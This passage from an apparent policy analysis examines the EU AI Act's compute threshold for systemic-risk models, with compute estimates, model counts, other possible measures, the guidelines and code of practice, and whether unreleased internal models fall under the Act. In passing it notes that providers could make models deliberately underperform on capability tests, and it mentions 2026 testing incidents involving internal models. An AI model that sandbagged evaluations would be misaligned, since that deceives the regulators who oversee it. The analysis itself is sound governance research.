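A more recent judgment suggests that courts will tolerate politically controversial technical decisions by the Commission. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to include some nuclear and gas activities in the EU's classification of sustainable investments. Austria argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The General Court of the European Union disagreed in *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), and rejected some of Austria's arguments about climate hazards as too speculative. The law firm Proskauer, in *General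 Court Upholds European Commission's Approach to Nuclear and Gas*, said the ruling confirmed the Commission's discretion. The renewable energy federation EREF (2025) complained that it gave the Commission broad leeway to introduce politically sensitive measures by delegated act.

If the Commission set the compute threshold so high that no existing model exceeded it, a challenger could argue that Parliament and the Council had made a political choice to place extra duties on the most advanced models, and that the Commission had undone it. The Commission could reply that Article 55 was still in force, since a model can also enter the upper tier through its actual capabilities or by designation. But it would struggle to explain how such a threshold reflected the state of the art. A court could annul the delegated act for that reason alone, without deciding whether the threshold was an essential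 element.

A tenfold increase backed by technical evidence would be much easier to defend, provided the leading models still exceeded the new threshold. The legal risk probably depends more on which models the increase leaves out than on its size. A reduction that captured many ordinary models would also be harder to defend, because the threshold would no longer identify the most advanced ones.

Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge an act without showing that it affects them, but companies and associations generally have to show direct concern. If a lower threshold brought a provider under Article 55, the provider would have a good argument for direct concern because it would acquire new duties. A civil society group that opposed a higher threshold would face the same obstacle as the three cities. Raising the threshold is therefore harder to challenge than lowering it,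 unless a government or an EU institution is willing to sue.

Even a successful challenge could come too late to make much difference. The judgment in Austria's case came more than three years after the Commission adopted the act at issue, and the litigation over car emissions lasted more than five years. A challenge does not by itself suspend a delegated act, so the new threshold would normally apply while the case was pending.

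### How long the power lasts

The Commission received these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used them by about 1 November 2028, nine months before the period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about 1 May 2029, three months before the period ends.

The date in May falls just before the European elections of June 2029. In 2024, Parliament held its last pre-election plenary session in late April. MEPs who wanted to stop the renewal would probably have to vote by late April 2029. The newly elected Parliament would have no say on the renewal, but it could still end the power later, because Article 97(3) allows Parliament or the Council to revoke it at any time. A revocation can apply to Article 51(3) alone, and it takes effect the day after its publication or on a later date set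 in the decision.

Revoking the Commission's power prevents later changes to the threshold but does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26. Parliament would need a Commission proposal and the Council's agreement to restore the old figure. An institution that opposes a new threshold therefore has to object within the three- or six-month period.

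If the power lapsed, the threshold would stay at its last value until an amending law changed it, but the rules would not stay equally strict. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024. If growth continued at anything like that rate, more models would cross the frozen threshold every year. Better algorithms would also allow increasingly capable models to stay below it. The Commission could still designate those models one by one, because its power to do so under Article 51(1) does not expire.

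## What a different threshold would change

If the compute threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26, most of the models that public estimates place above the current threshold would fall below the new one, including the only two European ones. Several of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which were among the best in the world, would probably fall below it too. A model would still legally belong in the upper tier if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. But the Commission would have to show that they did, whereas today the provider has to show why the extra duties should not apply.

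### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the weights that training adjusts) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to correct it. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

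Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the present threshold and well below 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count in this calculation.

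Estimating from the hardware also gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, if 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 65 days.

Both methods need figures that many companies keep secret. Without those figures, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, which is much less reliable. When it tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the threshold.

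A threshold's effect also depends on which compute counts toward it. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, but the rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They acknowledge that newer methods make it harder to decide what counts, for example when one model generates the training data for another.

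The AI Office mostly has to trust the compute figure that the provider reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regulator with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to check reported figures or find undisclosed training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

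### What the presumption does

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Providers will usually learn this before training ends because, as the EU AI Act's *Recital 112* explains, they plan large runs and reserve computing capacity well ahead. The AI Office can therefore talk to the provider before the model reaches the market. The recital stresses this early contact for open-source models, since safeguards may be harder to add after release.

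The provider can contest the classification in its notification, but it has to demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The duties apply until the challenge succeeds.

A provider whose model falls below the threshold does not have to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(a), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still covers every general-purpose model that has them, however little compute went into it, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission of any such model. Suppose the threshold were 10^26 and a company trained a world-leading model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The company would still legally have to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, but it would judge for itself whether its model matched the most advanced ones, and the Act contains no score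 or benchmark for that. If the company decided that the model fell short, the AI Office would have to find out about the model, evaluate it and argue that it qualified, or the Commission would have to designate the model individually, possibly after it was already on the market.

The Commission may also have to prove more than capability. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. The wording of Article 51(1) suggests otherwise, since it classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions. But a provider below the threshold would still have good reason to raise the argument.

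For an acknowledged leader, the burden of proof probably shifts only modestly. AI companies publish benchmark tables to show that their new models beat the competition, and the Commission could cite those tables as evidence against them. The shift matters much more for models slightly behind the leaders, such as the mid-sized models of the large American labs or the strongest models with downloadable weights. Whether such a model "matches" the most advanced ones is open to argument, and an office with about 40 safety staff will not argue every case. The Commission can also fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and fault is easier to prove when a provider overlooked a numerical threshold than when it misjudged its own rank.

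A higher threshold would change the legal status of older models. A model at the level of the original GPT-4 from 2023 is far from the most advanced today, but the compute threshold still places it in the upper tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption. If the threshold rose above the compute used to train it, the model would no longer belong in that tier unless the Commission designated it.

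### Models above each line

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 operations. It found another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number today is certainly higher. The list is also worldwide and includes models from ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, while the Act applies only to models on the EU market.

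Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. The other eight, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from OpenAI and Google. Sorting the 25 by compute shows how much depends on exactly where the threshold is set.

| Threshold | Models at or above it, of the 25 | Their developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
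| More than 3 × 10^25 | 11 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
| 10^26 | 2 | xAI and, speculatively, Anthropic |

The French company Mistral is the only European developer on the list. Epoch AI estimates Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, both with low confidence. Tripling the threshold would have been enough to take both models out of the upper tier while keeping the largest models of Google, Meta and OpenAI in it. A tenfold increase, to 10^26, would have removed Meta as well. If the aim is to help European companies, these figures suggest that a tenfold increase is much larger than necessary, though Mistral's newer models may have taken more compute.

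The number of models above 10^26 has grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of around 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The median passes 200 by 2030. These totals exclude models made by further training an existing one, so the number of products could be larger. The projection assumes, among other things, that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year.

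Data from Anthropic suggest that compute has become a poorer guide to which models are the best. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These models include some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

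Anthropic did not say which models were below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, thought the statement left open that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26, and guessed that several versions of the mid-tier Opus were below it. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would keep Anthropic's strongest models in the upper tier and release much of the rest of its range. This is only an informed guess, but it fits a statement about "most" models.

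### Less compute for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

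C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family isolates k, because those models share their algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

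At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations when negotiators settled on the threshold in 2023 would take 216 (6 × 6 × 6) times fewer three years later, or about 5 × 10^22. That is less than the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. This is an extrapolation from a very uncertain estimate. Depending on which Llama family they use, Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. They also assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test.

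By the same figures, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score if algorithms don't change. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 a year, so raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 corresponds to roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. A developer that cut a training run's compute by 10% to avoid the presumption would lose only about 0.02 points, or less than two weeks of progress.

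The threshold should fall sixfold a year only if the aim is to track a fixed level of danger. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the compute behind the largest models has been rising, so a threshold that followed this definition would usually rise too. The definition of systemic risk concerns actual or foreseeable harm, and a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 does not become harmless because better models exist in 2027. Society may have adapted in the meantime, as Erben and colleagues point out, but that needs to be shown for each risk. Much of the disagreement about the number is about which of these two definitions should guide it. Article 51(3), which refers to the "state of the art", fits the comparison with the most advanced models better.

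Even on that reading, if one developer needs several times less compute than its rivals for the same result, no single compute threshold separates the best models from the rest. McCandlish believes that Anthropic is such a developer, though he has no access to the others' training data.

### The debate over the number

Almost everyone who has commented on the EU's threshold wants the Commission to reconsider it, but for different reasons. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted relief for their own companies, while experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, but it allows rebuttals only "exceptionally", which leaves little room for a model that is merely unremarkable. An easier rebuttal could free ordinary models from the presumption one by one without changing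 the threshold.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but on Epoch AI's median projection, even their recommended 10^26 FLOP would cover about 30 by January 2027. They support using compute mainly for practical reasons. A provider can estimate it before training, outsiders can in principle check it, and it tracks how much money a developer has. They consider it the best proxy available before release, but acknowledge that its link with capability has weakened.

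Newer models also improve by using more compute when they answer a question, and raising or lowering the training threshold would not capture this. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of these reasoning models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act's threshold nor any of the other threshold regimes it compares covers this use of compute.

A similar argument is going on in the United States, with the positions partly reversed. Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said a rule based on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and considers that reasonable.

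David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he warned that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and could give better-funded labs an advantage. Anthropic is one of those labs, so it has a stake in the stricter rules it supports. But the data it has offered contradict the idea that all leading models are near 10^27, though Sacks could still be right about other companies. His point about small developers is also weaker against a proposal limited to large developers than against the EU's threshold, which applies to developers of any size.

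If the Commission reconsiders 10^26, it has good reason to take the new figures seriously, because the argument for that threshold assumes that the most advanced models are above it. In April, Bertuzzi described updating the threshold as a choice between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules, and the Commission appears to have published no draft since. But if the threshold stays at 10^25, more ordinary models will cross it. The AI Office will then receive more notifications about models that nobody considers dangerous, and it may have less time for the ones that matter.

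### Other numbers and other measures

The Commission could also set the threshold below 10^25, have it adjust automatically or give more weight to criteria other than compute. The table shows the likely effects, based on models with public figures.

| Option | Likely to bring in | Likely to release | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | Nobody | Mistral, Nvidia and others just above the present line | Delegated act |
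| 10^26 | Nobody | The same companies, Meta and many Claude models | Delegated act |
| 5 × 10^24 | Alibaba and more of Meta's models | Nobody | Delegated act |
| One-tenth of the largest training run | Nobody at present | Mistral, and efficient developers if a rival trains a far larger model | Possibly a delegated act |
| Capability score | Developers of small but strong models, such as OpenAI and possibly DeepSeek | Older models, but only if the score replaced compute | Delegated act to add it; amending law to replace compute |
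| Number of users | Providers of popular models, possibly including Mistral | Nobody, as long as it is an extra criterion | Delegated act on Annex XIII |
| Size of the company | Nobody | Smaller developers, possibly including Mistral | Amending law |

**A lower threshold** would quickly cover many more models. Halving it would bring in Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. As the threshold fell, it would presumably also cover models from some smaller European developers, though few of them appear in public compute estimates. A lower threshold makes more sense for particular kinds of model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with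 10^24 operations, because of the unusual data it works with. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, mentions "additional thresholds" as one way to update the rules. One of these could be a lower threshold for biological models, provided they count as general-purpose.

**A moving threshold** would keep the number of models manageable. Epoch AI happens to forecast how many notable models a year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which is the formula that Erben and colleagues discuss. Its median for 2030 is 11, with a range from 3 to 56 across its scenarios. Under a fixed line of 10^26, the total by then would be 235, or anywhere from 61 to 528. (That total includes models from earlier years, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.)

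The formula works less well at picking out the right models. xAI's Grok-3 used the most compute of any model on Epoch AI's list, 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, would have been above it, and Anthropic's much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet below. If some company now trains a model with 10^27 operations, as Sacks suggests, the threshold would be 10^26, and Anthropic's efficient models would again fall below it.

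**A capability score** comes closest to what the Act is meant to measure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 operations because they are small. But they score between 2.16 and 2.47 on Ho and colleagues' scale, all above GPT-4.5. A minimum score of 2.0 would have covered them, and if it had replaced the compute threshold, it would have excluded GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Chinese developers that train with less compute could also be affected. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, almost twice what it used, and DeepSeek-V2 performed like one trained with more than four times its real compute.

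With a threshold based on benchmark scores, the AI Office would lose much of its advance notice, because nobody knows a model's score until after training. Ho and colleagues warn that scores also depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and the compute a model may use to answer, and that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model could do well on these and know little about viruses, for example. Providers would also have an incentive to make their models do badly on the relevant tests. A fixed score would go out of date, as a fixed amount of compute does. AI companies are discussing another measure among themselves, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. It also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in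 which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it would miss some of the gains that make compute an unreliable measure.

**The number of users** indicates how far a model's errors or biases can spread, but not how capable the model is. A powerful model that only a few companies use might be just as dangerous as a popular one, and a provider can count its users only after release. User numbers are therefore better used to designate models that the compute threshold misses than to replace the threshold. European providers have a mixed interest in such a test because success at home makes them more likely to meet it.

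**Criteria based on the company** would put the duties on those who can best afford them. Anthropic's proposal applies the 10^25 compute threshold only to large developers. In the EU, a similar rule might exempt Mistral but not Meta, depending on the cutoff lawmakers chose. But Article 51 classifies models, and a provider's turnover or research budget is a poor guide to what its model can do. A small company with an efficient method could therefore release a very capable model without any of the extra duties, unless the capability test in Article 51(1)(a) stayed in place.

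The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises relying on a single quantitative measure more generally, because it departs from the principle that laws should not favour particular technologies. Combining measures would meet part of that criticism. For example, the Commission could raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25 and add a minimum capability score, which would release Mistral's two listed models and older American ones of similar size while bringing in small models that perform like large ones. The Commission would have to be confident in the benchmark, because providers who now dispute the compute figure could also dispute the capability score.

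## Changes made through guidelines, the code of practice and Commission decisions

The European Commission can change much of what the systemic-risk duties mean in practice without amending the Act or adopting a delegated act. It can revise its guidelines, which is the quickest option, have the code of practice updated, or decide whether a single model belongs in the upper tier. It cannot add a duty to Article 55 or remove one, and that limit matters in a current dispute over whether the duties cover AI models that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

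### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform, but gives companies no simple test for whether a model qualifies. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech does not qualify, but an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can.

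The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because several of its reference models came from academic and non-profit research groups, and it decided these models were not typical of those the Act should cover. The public consultation opened on 22 April 2025, the AI Board saw a later version on 30 June, and the Commission published the final text on 18 July. The tenfold change therefore took less than three months, whereas changing the compute threshold by delegated act would take about nine months to a year.

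The 10^23 threshold determines who has the basic duties in Article 53. The guidelines also affect the upper tier through their rules on modified models and on counting compute.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55 for the modified version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and that it may change its approach. Because the Act gives no figure, the Commission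 could, for example, lower the limit from a third to a tenth.

The rules on counting compute could matter more, because they help determine which models exceed the compute threshold. The Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate training data that the provider keeps private, even if the provider later discards most of that data. But a provider that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. If the Commission dropped that exception, some small models would probably exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations.

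The Commission says its list of exceptions may change, but any new version must still fit Article 51, which refers to the compute used for the model's own training. The guidelines also allow a 30% error margin, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 operations could have taken up to 1.17 × 10^25.

The guidelines do not bind providers or the courts, but they do constrain the Commission, which has said it will base its enforcement on them. Under EU case law, an authority that publishes such rules cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that followed the guidelines would therefore have a strong argument against a fine, even if a court later read the Act more strictly.

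The guidelines have no fixed revision date. The Commission has promised to review them as soon as experience, technology, enforcement or court judgments make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. Member states can ask for an update under Article 96. The omnibus, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to involve the AI Board when it issues guidelines, but the board cannot block them.

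### The code of practice and what could replace it

The code of practice is much more detailed than Article 55, so revising it could make compliance considerably easier or harder. Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the code's review and adaptation "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no date. The AI Office can invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, other companies, academics and independent experts can support the work. The first version took more than nine months to draft. The Commission must then assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result.

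Because signing is voluntary, the Commission cannot impose a revised code on a company that rejects it. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories to an adequate code follow it. Providers that don't sign must instead explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the code were revised and the Commission then found the current version inadequate, signatories that kept to the current version would lose most of the advantage of having signed.

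The Commission can also clarify the code without revising it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the part of the code about who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. It includes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a cautious provider has good reason to follow it.

Providers can also learn from the AI Office's enforcement. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the office's first formal information requests covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent them on 24 August, a week earlier than the date Mills gave.

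Until July 2026, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Act did not explain what this would have meant for companies that had not signed the code. Parliament and the Council removed the power in the omnibus because they did not consider formal approval strictly necessary. The Commission now only publishes its assessment, so it can endorse a revised code more easily but can't give it any extra legal force.

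The omnibus left in place Article 56(9), which gives the Commission a stronger power. The Commission can adopt an implementing act that sets common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and these would apply to every provider, including Meta. It can do this only if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The code was ready in time, so the AI Office would now have to find a code inadequate after the Commission has endorsed it. That would be awkward but possible, since the Commission must evaluate the code regularly and the technology is changing fast. The common rules could specify which tests a provider must run before release, for example, but they could not create a duty that has no basis in Article 53 or 55.

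In the longer term, the Commission expects harmonised standards to replace the code. Unlike the code, these standards give providers who follow them a presumption of conformity. Parliament or a member state could formally object to a standard, but the Commission would decide how to respond. If the Commission requested a standard and the result was late or unsatisfactory, the Commission could adopt its own common specifications by implementing act. All of this is likely to be slow. Parliament and the Council used the omnibus to postpone the high-risk rules partly because the standards for them were late.

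### Decisions on individual models

When a provider contests the compute presumption, the Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises the provider to add details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider can't avoid the duties in Article 55 by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe enough, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting those duties.

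The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and does not regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. The same model should therefore have a better chance of an exemption in 2027 than it would have had in 2025. If the relevant facts change substantially after an exemption is granted, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then withdraw the exemption.

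In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission wrote in its online FAQ about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a model that took relatively little compute to train but works well as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

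After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission has had the power to take these decisions since 2 August 2025. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article does not expressly require the Commission to publish individual decisions or its reasons for them. The omnibus, by contrast, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches involving the AI systems it supervises, and to name the companies. Without a similar rule for models, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the Commission was being too generous with exemptions.

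### Models in testing or internal use

The 2026 testing incidents, which according to Soares involved Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not released and may never release. In one break-in, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš noted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The question matters beyond these incidents because AI companies also use such models to help develop new ones.

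**The argument that the Act already applies before a model's release** starts with two provisions. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission usually arises before training ends. Neither rule would achieve much if the duties began only on release. Parliament and the Council also wrote in a recital that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

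The Commission's guidelines support this reading in two ways. First, they count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run its commercial chatbot would probably meet this condition. Second, they treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from data, as the same model. If one version is already on the EU market, the duties would also cover an unreleased version from the same run.

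The Commission's new procedural rules also suggest that it expects to act before release in some cases. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures against a provider, in particular to prevent the provider from making a model available on the market. However, an implementing act cannot extend the scope of the law it implements.

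**The argument that the Act does not apply** relies on its definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that keeps a model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone. For AI systems, the Act also covers supply for the company's "own use", but it has no such wording for models. The omission could be an oversight, but a court could also conclude that Parliament and the Council intended it.

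Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The powers are also harder to apply if an American company tests a model in the United States and never offers it in Europe, because the link to the EU market is then weak, even if the model causes damage in Europe.

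The Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a test incident in May, which suggests it considers at least some testing incidents reportable. But the Commission's statement about when the duties apply doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market.

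The Commission's case is strongest for unreleased versions of a model already on sale in the EU. It is also reasonable for a new model that a company plans to release there, because the duty to notify clearly begins before release. It is less clear whether the company must meet all of Article 55 before release, since the definition excludes models in development. The case is weakest for a model that a company uses only for its own research outside the EU.

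New guidelines could resolve much of this in practice. The Commission could explain when internal use is "essential" for a product, whether that includes using a model to develop the next one, and which incidents during testing a provider must report. It could also describe the safeguards it expects. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these could include restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. Most large providers would probably comply rather than risk a fine.

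But guidelines can't override the exclusion for research models or make a company a provider if it does not meet the definition. If a company refused to cooperate over a purely internal model, the Commission would have to take a decision against it and defend it in court, which could take years. To bring such models clearly under the Act, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the definitions, for example by adding "own use" for systemic-risk models. The Commission could not do this by delegated act, because its delegated powers over models do not include the definitions in Article 3.

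### Comparison with a formal amendment

An amending law takes longer to adopt and is harder to reverse than new guidelines, but it is the only option in the table that can change the duties themselves.

| Route | Speed | Legal strength | Reversal | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Less than three months in 2025, from consultation to publication | Not binding on providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Easy; the Commission can amend or withdraw them | The Commission must involve the AI Board; no veto |
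| Revised code of practice | More than nine months for the first version | Voluntary | Requires another round of drafting | Many groups can take part; no vote in Parliament or the Council |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | No deadline; the AI Office must first find the code inadequate | Binding on all providers | Requires another implementing act | A committee of member states votes; Parliament has no veto |
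| Harmonised standard | Probably several years | Voluntary, but creates a presumption of conformity | Slow, unless the Commission withdraws its recognition | Parliament or a member state can object; the Commission decides |
| Decision on one model | No deadline | Binding on the provider | The Commission can reconsider; a designated provider can ask after six months | None directly; the courts can review it |
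| Amending law | Just over eight months for the omnibus, usually longer | Binding on providers, the Commission and the courts | Requires another law | Parliament and the Council must both agree |

The lack of a veto over guidelines matters more when the Commission loosens the rules than when it tightens them. A company that considers new guidelines too strict can ignore them and, if the Commission takes a decision against it, challenge that decision in court. People who consider them too lenient have no comparable option, because the EU courts generally don't hear direct challenges to non-binding guidance and there may never be a decision to contest. Parliament can question the Commission and pass critical resolutions, but it would need a new law to overrule the guidelines, and only the Commission can propose one. A lenient interpretation could therefore last for years without a court examining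 it, although a later Commission could withdraw it within months.

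## Amending the Act through an omnibus package or a separate law

Only a new EU law can repeal, suspend or rewrite the duties in Article 55. The Digital Omnibus on AI took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the AI Act took more than three years. Parliament and the Council can loosen or tighten a proposal, so a bill that starts as a simplification can end up adding new bans, as the omnibus did.

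### From proposal to law

A majority of all MEPs can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 TFEU, and a simple majority of member states in the Council can do the same under Article 241. The Commission can refuse but must give reasons, and if it agrees, it still writes the text. MEPs who asked for stricter safety tests could therefore receive a proposal that does much less, or one that also removes other duties. Article 112(10) of the Act adds some pressure by requiring the Commission to propose necessary amendments, but the Commission judges what is necessary.

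Parliament and the Council receive the proposal at the same time, and each works out its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in informal talks called trilogues to agree on a common text. If they succeed, Parliament can approve the text by a majority of the votes cast and the Council by a qualified majority. The treaties set no deadline for this first reading, and some proposals stay there for years.

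Without an early deal, the Council adopts its own version and the second reading begins. Parliament then has three months, or four with an extension, to respond. It needs a majority of all MEPs to amend or reject the Council's version. If it does neither in time, that version becomes law. MEPs trying to save a duty in Article 55 would therefore have a better chance at first reading, when absent colleagues don't count against them. If the two institutions still disagree after the second reading, a conciliation committee has up to eight weeks to agree on a joint text, and the proposal fails if it can't.

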